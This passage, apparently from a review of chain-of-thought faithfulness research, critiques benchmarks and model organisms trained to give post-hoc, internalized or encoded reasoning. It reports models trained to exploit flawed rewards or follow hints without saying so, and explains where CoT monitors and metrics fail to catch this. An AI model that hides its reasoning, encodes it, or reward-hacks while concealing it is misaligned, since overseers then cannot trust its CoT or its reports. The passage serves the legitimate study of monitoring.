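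Simulatability had little chance of succeeding because both explanations support the same answer. A simulator that reads either one will usually predict that answer, so the scores tie. Testing the simulator on related questions might work better, since a reader who thinks Rihanna is a lawyer will predict whether she appears in court differently than one who doesn't.

The design of the analogy task may explain why CC-SHAP appears to succeed on one model and fail on the other. "Paris is a city in France" is true for both copies, so the tester has to use the copy with the moved capital, the only one for which an explanation is unfaithful. As a result, the faithful explanation is always about a city and the unfaithful one is always about a capital. A metric that is sensitive to this difference in wording will get most of the pairs right or most of them wrong, whether or not it measures faithfulness.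 The filler tokens metric varies similarly on this task across three sizes of instruction-tuned Qwen, scoring 0.934 at 7 billion parameters, 0.358 at 32 billion and 0.218 at 72 billion.

The other scores depend on the model too. On fact checking, filler tokens scored 0.828 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen in the table but only 0.578 for the instruction-tuned version of the same size. For the 72-billion-parameter version, paraphrasing scored higher (0.758) than filler tokens (0.538).

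Some of the weak results may come from how the paper corrupted the CoTs. Its version of adding mistakes swaps one word for an opposite so that the text no longer makes sense, which produced "Tokyo is a city in desert". In one paraphrasing example, the small model doing the rewording added a final answer that wasn't in the original text. Early answering kept only the first third of the characters, often cutting a word in half. A CoT saying that the baseball player Satchel Paige professionally plays hurling became "Satchel Paige profess", and the probability of the correct "No" fell from 0.96 to 0.05, probably because the fragment suggested that he did play baseball professionally. When Zaman and Srivastava cut the text at more natural points, the gap between the two models narrowed on every task except the analogies.

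### What the filler-token score measures here

The filler tokens metric also improved when a single "..." replaced the whole explanation, instead of three dots replacing each character. Its diagnosticity rose from 0.828 to 0.948 for Qwen on fact checking and from 0.585 to 0.765 for Gemma on multi-hop questions. The paper interprets this to mean that a more natural corruption gives a more robust metric.

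There is a simpler explanation. Let *p*(*u*) and *p*(*v*) be the probabilities of the answer after the faithful and unfaithful explanations, and *p′* its probability after the dots. Once a single "..." has replaced the explanation, the model reads exactly the same text in both cases, so *p′* is the same too. The difference between the two scores is then

[*p*(*u*) − *p′*] − [*p*(*v*) − *p′*] = *p*(*u*) − *p*(*v*)

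The dots cancel out, so the comparison depends only on which explanation makes the model more confident in its answer. The results fit this account closely. With one short string, Qwen scored 0.786 on the analogies whether the string was made of dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks. The small differences on other tasks could come from pairs whose two explanations lead to different answers, because *p′* no longer cancels in those pairs. With three dots per character, a longer explanation gets more dots, which probably just adds noise to the comparison.

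So the benchmark gives little evidence that a large drop on the filler-token metric shows the model needed its CoT. In one of the paper's examples, the dots raised the probability of the right answer from 0.85 to 0.95, for a score of −0.11. Such a pair still counts as a success if the other explanation scores even lower.

### Yes-or-no and continuous scores

Zaman and Srivastava compared the binary and continuous versions of each corruption metric on Qwen. Each cell lists the binary result followed by the continuous one.

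| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.496 → 0.756 | 0.501 → 0.534 | 0.488 → 0.566 | 0.488 → 0.468 |
| Filler tokens | 0.500 → 0.828 | 0.500 → 0.561 | 0.444 → 0.630 | 0.495 → 0.682 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 → 0.534 | 0.530 → 0.590 | 0.517 → 0.614 | 0.485 → 0.542 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.571 → 0.556 | 0.501 → 0.535 | 0.531 → 0.425 | 0.510 → 0.448 |

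The continuous version did better in 12 of the 16 comparisons. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* has since adopted the continuous score for its corruption metrics, citing this work.

The gains are largest for filler tokens, partly because of the test's design. If both explanations in a pair lead to the same answer and nearly the same row of dots replaces them, the answer will change in both cases or in neither. The binary version therefore gives both explanations the same score on almost every pair, which puts its overall score close to 0.5. The gains for early answering and adding mistakes are mostly smaller, but they are fairer evidence because the altered texts still differ within a pair, so a binary score could have separated them.

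*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, by the same two researchers, cites the benchmark as a reason to use a single "..." but applies the binary version of the metric. The benchmark doesn't support that combination, because the improvement from a single "..." was for continuous scores, and a binary score with identical dots would tie even more often.

With continuous scores, diagnosticity also counts a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.5. Early answering and filler tokens barely changed Gemma's probabilities, yet both metrics had high diagnosticity for Gemma on fact checking. Zaman and Srivastava take the small changes as a sign that some metrics may be too sensitive to noise. A metric can therefore order most pairs correctly and still be of little use for deciding whether a single CoT is faithful.

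### Whether the edits worked

The labels are right only if the model believes the new fact and uses it to answer. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by comparing the perplexity of the two explanations, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. A model that believes Rihanna is a researcher should have lower perplexity on the explanation that includes this fact.

The faithful explanation had the lower perplexity in nearly all the fact-checking pairs, a smaller majority of the multi-hop and counting pairs, and fewer than half of the analogy pairs. The paper suggests that the prompt conflicts with what the models learned about famous capitals, and it calls the analogy results from prompt editing unreliable. The perplexity check may be partly responsible, since "The capital of France is Paris" is a common sentence that would have low perplexity anyway. Either way, CC-SHAP's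 score of 0.939 on the analogies shouldn't count in its favor. Its scores on the other tasks range from 0.442 to 0.598.

Perplexity shows that a model expects a statement, but not that it used the statement to answer. For fact checking, the answer is better evidence. An unedited model should say that Rihanna is a singer, so a "No" suggests that the new fact had an effect. The other three tasks lack this evidence because the right answer is the same with or without the edit. A model that ignores the new fact about Lyon will still complete the analogy with "France".

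The check also reveals a problem with the benchmark. A metric that ignored the answer and gave less surprising explanations a higher score would have a diagnosticity close to 1 on fact checking, higher than any metric in the main table. Even counting the words shared by the prompt and the explanation would work well, because the prompt contains "researcher" and only the faithful explanation repeats it. The fact-checking task therefore fails the requirement that a trivial method should do badly, at least when the edit is in the prompt. Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as "Rihanna's neighbor is a lawyer", would make simple word matching useless.

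Object counting may allow another shortcut, since one copy has the true facts. In the paper's worked example, the tester scores that copy, whose facts include that a dog is an animal and a saxophone is an instrument. If the tester usually scores the copy with the true facts, a text-only judge could pick the faithful explanation by picking the true one.

Editing the weights removes the fact from the prompt, so word matching no longer helps. With MEMIT, filler tokens scored 0.498 on fact checking, 0.496 on object counting and 0.768 on the analogies. The fact-checking result is hard to interpret because the edits did much worse on the perplexity check for that task. On object counting, the edits did better on that check than those in the prompt, but filler tokens still fell from 0.630 to chance. The paper averages over the three tasks and concludes that the editing method makes no substantial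 difference overall. For filler tokens, that average hides a loss on two tasks and a gain on the analogies, where wording is most likely to interfere.

### Explanations that the model didn't write

Zaman and Srivastava wrote most of the benchmark's explanations from templates or with GPT-4o, because a model's own explanation may not mention the edited fact, in which case neither text in the pair would be clearly unfaithful. These synthetic explanations make the labels more reliable, but they are a sentence or two long and cite the fact directly, while a real CoT might include a page of other material.

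They repeated the test on Qwen with explanations that the edited models wrote themselves, up to 100 tokens long:

| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |
| Early answering | 0.505 | 0.598 | 0.501 | 0.485 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.476 | 0.514 | 0.489 | 0.430 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.596 | 0.510 | 0.534 | 0.670 |
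| CC-SHAP | 0.510 | 0.452 | 0.452 | 0.568 |

Paraphrasing replaced filler tokens as the top-ranked metric. The paper reports no statistically significant difference between synthetic and model-written explanations when averaged over tasks, and defends the synthetic ones because they are consistent and take few resources to produce. But on fact checking, the metric that the paper recommends fell from 0.828 to 0.485, which is a large drop.

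Bad labels explain some of this. In the analogy and counting tasks, the models' explanations often didn't reflect the edits, so even a perfect metric would have had nothing to detect. The paper doesn't report that problem for fact checking. Another possible cause is that the models often stated their answer in the explanation, as the prompt asked them to. Both texts would then make the model almost certain of its answer, so the filler tokens metric would have little to compare. If so, the metric would have the same problem with ordinary CoTs, which usually end with the answer.

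### The preprint and the published paper

An earlier preprint of the paper concluded that the metrics often failed to beat a random baseline. Angdembay and colleagues still cited the work for that finding in July 2026. The published abstract instead reports that performance varies and that the filler tokens metric does best overall. Several changes in the method help explain the difference.

The published paper scores ties differently from the preprint. In the preprint's tables for model-written explanations, simulatability had a diagnosticity between 0.000 and 0.083, which looks far worse than guessing. These values were low because the metric tied on nearly every pair and the preprint counted each tie as a failure. The published values are between 0.500 and 0.505. The published paper also drops a metric called Counterfactual Edits, which had scored between 0.000 and 0.001.

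The other major change is the sign of the continuous score. The preprint described the score as the size of the change in probability, whether it rose or fell, while the published version counts only a fall as evidence of faithfulness. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.97 after the faithful explanation, 0.90 after the unfaithful one and 0.99 after the dots:

| Scoring | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation | Preferred |
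|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | 0.02 | 0.09 | Unfaithful |
| Signed drop | −0.02 | −0.09 | Faithful |

If the dots usually raise the model's confidence, changing the sign rule turns most of the wrong rankings into right ones. This probably happened with the larger models. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen on object counting, the filler-token score rose from 0.195 in the preprint to 0.942 in the published paper, while the paraphrasing score fell from 0.847 to 0.117.

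The signed score makes sense for filler tokens but is harder to justify for paraphrasing. A paraphrase is supposed to leave the answer unchanged, so a CoT should score highest when the probability doesn't change. Under the published formula, 1 − (*p* − *p′*), a paraphrase that raises the probability by 0.1 scores 1.1, higher than the 1.0 for no change. Some of paraphrasing's poor results may therefore reflect the signed score and not the idea behind the metric.

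The published results are also consistent with the more pessimistic interpretation. Of the 40 scores for CoT metrics in the main table, 11 are below 0.5, and filler tokens was the only CoT metric significantly better than chance on the multi-hop task.

### Metrics the design cannot test

This test requires a metric that can score an explanation the tester supplies. That rules out Counterfactual Edits, which changes the question and checks whether the model's new explanation mentions the change, and the verbalization rate, which depends on what a model writes after seeing a hint. Both require the model to write a new explanation, so the prepared pair is no longer relevant.

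The design also needs a separate score for each explanation. It can't test metrics that give one number for a whole dataset, such as Lanham and colleagues' area above the early-answering curve, or metrics that adjust each score using statistics from the rest of the dataset.

The unlearning metric of Tutek and colleagues meets both conditions, since a tester can train a model to forget any sentence. It wasn't one of the six metrics the paper tested. Testing it would require editing facts in the model's weights rather than in the prompt, because unlearning "Rihanna is a researcher" would have little effect if the prompt still stated it.

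Even for metrics that fit the design, the pairs represent only one kind of unfaithfulness, in which the explanation states something the model doesn't believe. A CoT that argues for the professor's answer without mentioning the professor may contain no such statement. A metric could have a diagnosticity of 1 on all four tasks and still fail to detect that this CoT is unfaithful.

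## Models trained with known reasoning faults or hidden dependencies

Training can change how a model uses its CoT, whereas editing one of its stored facts does not. For example, a tester might train a model to write reasoning it doesn't need, then check whether a metric gives that reasoning a low score. Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained fault a "model organism", after the fruit flies and worms that biologists use to study particular processes.

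### Three faulty models and a healthy control

In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open-weight reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. They trained each version on 5,000 examples of each of three kinds of puzzle: counting the swaps needed to make a string of zeros and ones alternate, working out dates and business days, and finding the largest connected group of ones in a grid (the "largest island"). Another model, Qwen3-4B, got at least 92.5% of these puzzles right with a CoT and at most 18% without one, so the puzzles seem to require written reasoning.

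| Version | CoTs in the training examples | What the prompt adds to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy control | Correct solutions | A request to think step by step |
| Post-hoc | The same correct solutions | The right answer and a request for plausible reasoning |
| Internalized | Solutions to a different kind of puzzle | An instruction to write about that other puzzle |
| Encoded | Correct solutions in a fixed code | The code and an example of its use |

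The post-hoc organism has the answer before it starts writing, so its CoT should only be a justification. The internalized organism writes about the wrong puzzle, so any useful reasoning has to happen inside the network. The encoded organism writes out its reasoning but substitutes other words for numbers and key terms, so a reader without the code can't follow it.

### Three scores from one formula

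Liu and colleagues tested these models with three corruption metrics of their own. Each compares the probability of the model's answer after its original CoT, *p*, with the probability of the same answer after a change.

- Necessity removes the CoT and tells the model not to reason. If the answer then has probability *p*ₙ, the score is (log *p* − log *p*ₙ) / −(log *p* + log *p*ₙ).
- Substantivity replaces the CoT with an equally long one about an unrelated puzzle, and tells the model to write about that puzzle. With a new probability of *p*ₛ, the score is (log *p* − log *p*ₛ) / −(log *p* + log *p*ₛ).
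- Paraphrasability has another model reword the CoT while keeping its meaning. With a new probability of *p*ₚ, the score is (log *p*ₚ − log *p*) / −(log *p*ₚ + log *p*).

All three scores lie between −1 and 1, and higher is healthier. A healthy CoT should have positive Necessity and Substantivity, because the answer should become less likely without it. Its Paraphrasability should be about 0, because rewording the CoT shouldn't change the answer's likelihood.

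Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 with the CoT and 0.2 without it. The natural logarithms are −0.105 and −1.609, so

Necessity = (−0.105 + 1.609) / (0.105 + 1.609) = 0.88

This seems right for a CoT that makes such a difference. But if the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.99, the CoT hardly matters, and the score is nearly as high:

Necessity = (−0.00100 + 0.01005) / (0.00100 + 0.01005) = 0.82

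The score depends only on the ratio of the two logarithms. When both probabilities are close to 1, this is roughly the ratio of the chances that the model gives some other answer, here 1% and 0.1%. A tenfold ratio scores 0.82 however small those chances are, but a drop in probability from 0.6 to 0.1, which would change most of the model's answers, scores only 0.64.

Dividing by the sum of the logarithms keeps the scores in a fixed range and gives the same score whether the tester adds up or averages the log-probabilities of a long answer's tokens. However, the formula magnifies tiny differences when *p* is very close to 1, which happens often because a CoT usually ends by stating the answer. This also affects paraphrasability, where a harmless rewording that lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.99 scores −0.82, which looks like strong evidence of a code. Reporting the raw drop in probability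 next to each score would expose these cases.

### Which metric detected which fault

Each metric detected the fault that Liu and colleagues designed it for. Compared with the healthy control, Necessity fell during training for the post-hoc organism, Substantivity for the internalized one, and Paraphrasability for the encoded one.

They measured these changes with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They subtracted each organism's average from the average before training, so a positive *d* means the organism scored lower. The paper plots the values but doesn't list them, and none is much above 1.5. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, a *d* of 1.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.86, and a *d* of 0.5 to 0.64. Even the clearest of these signals would therefore misclassify a fair number of individual CoTs.

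Some other results were less clear. On the largest-island puzzles, the encoded organism's Paraphrasability signal was strongest early in training and then faded. The encoded organism should have had about the same Substantivity as the healthy model, because its coded text contains the real reasoning. But on the date puzzles, its Substantivity was still lower at the end of training, so it looked partly internalized.

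Paraphrasability was also hard to interpret on its own. When Liu and colleagues varied the rewording method, the encoded organism's average score stayed between −0.02 and −0.05, smaller in magnitude than the standard deviation of the scores (0.04 to 0.06). In the main experiments, the healthy control also scored below zero on at least two of the three tasks. A tester can see the fault only by comparing the organism with the same model before training, a comparison that someone testing an unfamiliar model can't make.

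*What Can Wittgenstein Teach Us About LLM Safety Research*, a post by a member of the project, argues that some legitimate reasoning may be hard to paraphrase because its exact wording matters, as it often does in a proof or a legal argument. A low Paraphrasability score would then reflect the subject matter rather than a hidden code.

### Whether the organisms have the intended faults

A test that plants a property in a model needs independent evidence that the model has that property. This evidence is missing for the post-hoc organism. Liu and colleagues reason that a CoT can't contribute to an answer that the prompt already gives. But the organism learned from the same correct solutions as the healthy control, and a model that writes out a correct solution may well use it, even if it could have copied the answer. Putting a wrong answer in the prompt would help settle this, since the model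 would be relying on the prompt if it repeated that answer and on something else if it corrected it.

When the tester removes the CoT to measure Necessity, the prompt still contains the answer, so almost any model could copy it, including the healthy control. Low Necessity therefore shows that the model organism doesn't need its CoT, but not whether it uses the CoT when there is one. The signal grew during training, which suggests that training had some effect beyond that of the prompt. Giving the healthy control the same prompts would show how large that effect was.

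For the internalized organism, accuracy provides a partial check. A model that really solves the puzzles internally should still get them right. These are the accuracies at the last checkpoint, in percent:

| Task | Healthy | Post-hoc | Internalized | Encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating string | 97 | 99 | 98 | 94 |
| Dates | 91 | 98 | 11 | 87 |
| Largest island | 99 | 100 | 48 | 61 |

On the date puzzles, the internalized organism's accuracy fell from 90% before training to 11%, slightly below Qwen3-4B's accuracy without CoT. The organism seems to have lost its useful reasoning without acquiring a hidden replacement. Liu and colleagues say they had trouble training this organism and the encoded one without losing accuracy, and suggest that this may explain some of the unexpected scores.

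Substantivity can't distinguish guessing from hidden reasoning, because it uses the probability of whatever answer the model gives, right or wrong. If a model writes irrelevant text and then guesses, replacing that text with other irrelevant text won't affect the guess much. Its Substantivity will be near zero, as it would be for a model with hidden reasoning. The 98% accuracy on the alternating strings is much better evidence of hidden reasoning, provided the CoTs contained nothing useful.

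The encoded organism raises a similar doubt. In the paper's example, the answer is right, but the coded text describes a grid containing numbers other than zero and one, when the actual grid contains only zeros and ones. The answer may therefore not have come from the coded steps.

### Training and testing on the same kind of text

There is a more serious problem with the Substantivity result. The internalized organism learned to write about an unrelated puzzle, and Substantivity replaces its CoT with text about an unrelated puzzle. The two steps even use the same prompt, an instruction to write about something else. The metric is therefore comparing one irrelevant CoT with another:

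| | Before the replacement | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy control | A relevant CoT and its usual prompt | An irrelevant CoT and an unfamiliar instruction |
| Internalized organism | An irrelevant CoT and its usual prompt | An irrelevant CoT and its usual prompt |

The organism is almost guaranteed to score near zero. This score confirms that training taught it to write irrelevant text, but provides very little evidence about whether Substantivity would detect internal reasoning in a model with an ordinary-looking CoT.

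The change is also bigger for the healthy control than for the organism. The control's answer may become less likely because it has lost its reasoning or because it was never trained on this kind of prompt. Liu and colleagues warn that removing or replacing a CoT may take some models further from their training data than others.

One remedy is to train and test with different fillers. A tester could train the organism on irrelevant reasoning and then replace its CoT with rows of dots, or do the reverse. If the answer stayed the same after both replacements, familiarity with one kind of filler couldn't explain the result. But the organism would still be easy to recognize from its text, because its CoTs are about the wrong puzzle.

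Simple text searches could probably find all three organisms. Counting the words shared by the question and the CoT would identify the internalized one, and unusual vocabulary would reveal the encoded one. In the paper's example, the post-hoc CoT opens by repeating the correct answer from the prompt. It would therefore also pass a verbalization test, since it mentions the information that supposedly determined its answer. The organisms don't meet the requirement that a trivial method should do badly at identifying them, and Liu and colleagues don't compare their metrics with a text-only judge.

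The healthy control has a different weakness, because Liu and colleagues define it as healthy. They treat the model's reasoning before the harmful training as the standard and assume that training on correct solutions doesn't make it worse. They acknowledge this, and their choice of puzzles makes it more plausible that the control is healthy, because a model that needs a CoT to solve a puzzle probably uses it. However, they measured that need on Qwen3-4B, not OLMo. If OLMo's reasoning already had some of these faults, the metrics would show only how much worse the training had made those faults.

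The experiment shows that the metrics respond to three crude changes in how a model writes and answers, and that the responses differ in roughly the expected way. A randomization test could not show as much. The experiment provides much weaker evidence that a low score on an unfamiliar model identifies the fault named in the paper.

### Models that learn to exploit a flawed reward

Researchers can also create a hidden dependency by rewarding it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If the reward has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task, a behavior called reward hacking.

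Anthropic extended its hint experiments by training Claude 3.7 Sonnet on questions with hints to wrong answers and rewarding it for choosing those answers. The model learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts. In more than half of the training environments, it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often invented reasons for the wrong answer, or worked toward the right one and then abruptly switched.

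The training makes the dependency much more certain than an ordinary prompt hint does. If the model would otherwise choose the hinted wrong answer 5% of the time, at least 95% of its hinted answers are due to the hint:

(0.99 − 0.05) / 0.99 = 0.95

A metric that requires CoTs to be complete should therefore give a low score to nearly all the CoTs that don't mention the dependency. But this doesn't establish how a corruption metric should score them. The model didn't need a CoT for these questions, so some CoTs may have had no effect on the answer, while others may have helped lead the model to it by arguing for it.

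*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) also found CoTs unreliable in this respect. It induced reward hacking in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by automatically searching for prompts that earn a high reward. Among models that hacked often, the optimized prompts described the hack in detail and fairly consistently. The CoTs of the models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently, and usually only in passing. Models that rarely hacked had low rates of disclosure with either method, but some of their apparent hacks may have been coincidences.

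In the 2026 conference paper *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to use hints without saying so. The model got 98% of multiple-choice questions right with hints and 38% without, and its CoTs never mentioned a hint. Hints therefore accounted for at least 61% of its correct answers on the hinted questions (60 of 98 percentage points).

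They then used a set of transcoders to look for the hidden dependency inside the network. These are small networks that others had trained to reproduce the original model's internal computation from a limited number of features. If a transcoder no longer fits the retrained model, the training has probably added something. Most of the misfit was in layers 20 to 23, and two features that were never active in the original model were active in the retrained one on every prompt tested.

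But only about a tenth of this change was tied to hints, and the transcoders couldn't separate the use of hints from harmless changes in format. The pattern of misfit was also nearly the same for correct and wrong hints (a correlation of 0.971). Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model has a general concealment mechanism, but a large format change on every prompt would also produce a high correlation. To separate the two explanations, they would need a second model that has the same training and format but openly mentions its hints.

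Guan and colleagues also trained model organisms to check their monitorability evaluations. The evaluations showed a clear drop in monitorability when the reward favored generally obscure CoTs, but only one of the 13 showed a drop when the reward penalized mentions of three specific topics.

### Early answering on models with a verified loophole

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) come closer to properly testing an existing metric. They trained models on math problems whose prompts contained the right answer disguised as a problem ID. In another version, the prompt did not contain the answer, but the automatic checker accepted any negative number. They built similar loopholes for programming tasks.

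To label a response to a prompt with a leaked answer, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and ran the model again. If the model now failed, they counted its original response as a hack. This tests each response for dependence on the leak, a check the post-hoc organism lacks. It can still mislabel responses to difficult problems, because a model that solved a problem without using the leaked answer may fail on the next try. Counting a response as a hack only if the model then gives the planted wrong answer, rather than any wrong answer, would rule out most of these errors.

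Their metric, TRACE, is a variant of early answering that measures how much reward the model's answers earn at each cut. The score is the area under the resulting curve, or roughly the average reward over all the cuts. In an invented example with five samples at each cut:

| Share of the CoT shown | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the loophole | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
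| Model that solves the problem | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

A high score means the model could earn the reward long before it finished reasoning. Wang and colleagues flag a response if its score exceeds the model's average score from before training.

The TRACE experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model on problems with and without leaked answers. Success was measured by F1, which combines the share of hacks found with the share of flags that are correct (1 is perfect). On math, TRACE scored close to 1.0, while a text-only judge with 72 billion parameters leveled off at about 0.7. On programming tasks, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a smaller judge stayed below 0.1. Since the judge could read the whole CoT, TRACE's advantage must come from its access to the model.

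This comparison is confounded because most of the honest responses came from prompts without a leaked answer, so a detector could have done well just by detecting whether the prompt contained the answer. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave prompts with loopholes to models trained with the loophole and to models trained without it, and TRACE again did better than the judge. There, the honest responses came from different models than the responses that used the loophole, so a detector could have succeeded by telling the models apart. Because the two designs have different weaknesses, a result that holds in both is fairly good evidence that TRACE tracks the use of the loophole.

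The negative-number loophole is a useful test for judges. Some models reasoned correctly and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. Almost nothing in the text was wrong, and the judge often missed these hacks. When TRACE cut the reasoning short, the models gave negative answers even at the earliest cutoffs, and the flawed checker accepted them.

Wang and colleagues also considered users who don't know what the loophole is. They sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed. It identified the leaked problem IDs. When they grouped the responses by the judge's verdicts instead, the model didn't find the leak.

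TRACE works because the loopholes are easier to exploit than the problems are to solve. But a model that uses no loophole will also score high if it finds the problem easy or keeps writing after it has finished, because it has the answer early in its CoT. Wang and colleagues note both limitations, and report that models trained on multiple-choice questions relied less on their CoTs, perhaps because they could guess from the options. The score is best read as measuring how early the answer is available, and other evidence is needed to show that a loophole is the reason.

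### A matched model that states its dependency

A low faithfulness score for a model that doesn't mention a dependency in its reasoning is better evidence that a metric works if a similar model that does mention it gets a high score. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built models that could serve as such a pair, although their aim was to make reward hacking easier to catch, not to test metrics.

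One experiment used three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The first had no special preparation, the second was trained on chains of thought that another model had edited to admit the influence of a hint, and the third was trained to ignore hints. All three then went through reinforcement learning with a reward that favored the hinted wrong answers.

| Preparation | Follows the hint | States its influence | Follows it silently |
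|---|---|---|---|
| None | At least 99% | 11% | 88% |
| Trained to admit hints | At least 99% | 94% | 6% |
| Trained to ignore hints | At least 99% | 1% | 99% |

These averages are for kinds of hint that didn't appear in the preparation. The last column is the share of all responses that follow the hint without saying so, or

(1 − share that state the influence) × share that follow the hint

To check whether the model's answer depended on the hint, Turpin and colleagues asked each question twice, with the hint pointing to a different option each time. They counted the model as influenced only if its answer followed the hint both times. A model that already preferred B would match a hint to B but not one to C, so this test excludes most of the coincidental matches that affect ordinary hint experiments.

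The unprepared model and the one trained to admit hints share a starting point and a flawed reward, follow hints equally often, and have similar accuracy on questions without hints (65% and 63%). The main known difference between them is whether their CoTs disclose the hint, so a metric meant to detect omissions should clearly separate them.

A corruption metric might not distinguish a model that discloses the hint from one that doesn't. As with KL-Nec in the earlier two-model hint test, this wouldn't necessarily be a fault, because both models could be copying the hinted answer.

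A language model judged whether each CoT stated the hint's influence, so the labels depend on the judge's standard. The trained model might also have learned to admit using a hint whenever it sees one, whether or not the hint influenced its answer. Such a habit is hard to detect because the model follows hints so often that the admission is almost always true. Testing for it would require cases where the hint is present but the model doesn't follow it.

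### What a stronger organism would need

The tester should first verify that the model's answer depends on the hint. Moving the hint to another option, as Turpin and colleagues did, is a good way to do this, and open-ended questions would make coincidental matches even rarer. The tester should repeat the check after training and keep only the questions where the answer reliably follows the hint.

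The next requirement is a matched control that states the dependency. Singhal and Kumar's results show why it should go through the same training as the silent model, because otherwise changes in format can swamp the difference of interest. But with only two models, searching for the word "hint" would separate them perfectly. Adding two models that don't follow the hint solves this problem:

| | CoT gives the hint as its reason | CoT doesn't mention the hint |
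|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the hint | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| Answer ignores the hint | Unfaithful | Faithful, if the stated reasons are the real ones |

With equal numbers in each cell, a search for mentions of the hint has an AUROC of 0.5, because it flags one faithful and one unfaithful group. A detector that only checks whether the model used the hint also scores 0.5. To do better, a metric has to test whether the reasoning stated in the CoT matches what the model did, which is what faithfulness means. The hardest model to build is the one whose CoT falsely credits the hint, because the tester would have to train it to name the hint while still choosing answers on other grounds, and then verify both.

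This assumes that a faithful CoT has to mention a hint that determined the answer. Someone who rejects that assumption would label the silent model differently. They could still use the model that falsely credits the hint, since giving a false reason for the answer is unfaithful under any definition of faithfulness.

Finally, the tester should choose the metric, including its filler text, its threshold and the checkpoint to examine, before building the organism. Liu and colleagues designed their faults and metrics together and measured three metrics on three tasks at four checkpoints, for a total of 36 comparisons per organism. Because they predicted which metric should respond to which fault, they had less room to choose among results after the fact. But signals appeared early in one case and late in another, which still left a choice of checkpoint that fixing one in advance would remove.

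It would help if a different team built the model organisms and produced the same fault in several ways. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) objects that the "ground truth" in existing tests remains tied to particular tasks and constructions. If a metric detected internal reasoning in a model trained on irrelevant puzzles, in one trained on dots, and in one whose CoTs read like ordinary solutions, it would be hard to argue that the metric detects only one kind of training text.

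## Answer accuracy as a confound in labels and in metrics

Models with trained faults may differ from models whose reasoning goes wrong without such training. To test metrics on ordinary CoTs, researchers have used human labels and problems with known solutions. In both cases, whether the answer is right can affect the metric's score, the label that the score is compared with, and which cases receive a score.

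### A metric that rises with accuracy

The simplest corruption metric removes the whole CoT and counts how often the answer stays the same. A high count is supposed to mean that the CoTs are post-hoc. Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes with this metric and found that a 13-billion-parameter model scored as more faithful than both smaller and larger ones.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on the same eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They used three families of open models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

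An accurate model's answers can rarely change when its CoT is removed, because all right answers to a question are the same. If a model gets 95% of the questions right with a CoT and 95% right without one, at least 90% of its answers must be the same both times. Since the metric rates a CoT as faithful only if the answer changes without it, it can rate at most 10% of the model's CoTs as faithful, however the model uses them.

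At first the data didn't show this pattern. Accuracy accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the scores (an R² of 0.025). Some of the weakest models also repeated their answers, but for a different reason. They tended to pick the same letter whatever the question was. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this habit by dividing by how often a model without a CoT picks the same letter after the options have been shuffled:

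normalized score = (share of answers unchanged by the CoT) / (share of letters unchanged by shuffling)

After the correction, R² rose to 0.74, with more accurate models scoring as less faithful. Bentham and colleagues took this correlation as a reason to doubt the metric, not as evidence that accurate models have less faithful CoTs, and they advised against measuring faithfulness by how often answers change.

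However, the correction itself produces part of the correlation. These are the scores it gives to three imaginary models on questions with four options:

| Model | Answers unchanged by the CoT | Letters unchanged by shuffling | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always right | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 |

A model that can identify the correct answer still picks it after the options are shuffled, so its letter stays the same only about a quarter of the time. Dividing by this small fraction raises its score. The figure of 0.74 therefore overstates how closely the original metric follows accuracy, although the problem with accurate models is real. The pattern also depends on the questions. If a model answered them correctly only when it wrote a CoT, removing the CoT would change many of its answers, so the model would be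 accurate and also count as faithful by this metric.

Not every metric tracks accuracy. The measure of hidden dependence in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* was only weakly or inconsistently associated with whether the answer was right. It was consistently associated with the model's uncertainty, and answers that scored as less faithful tended to be less certain. Uncertainty is therefore another possible confounder, and it may explain one of the stranger results below.

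### The labels in FaithCoT-Bench

Bentham and colleagues had no labels to compare their scores with. FaithCoT-Bench, by Shen and colleagues, provides labels for individual CoTs. Four models answered 378 questions on logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts in language-model reasoning labeled each CoT separately, then discussed the cases where they disagreed or had little confidence. Finally, they checked each other's labels and discarded any case they couldn't settle. Their final agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. Because it was measured after discussion, it doesn't show how often two people would reach the same verdict independently.

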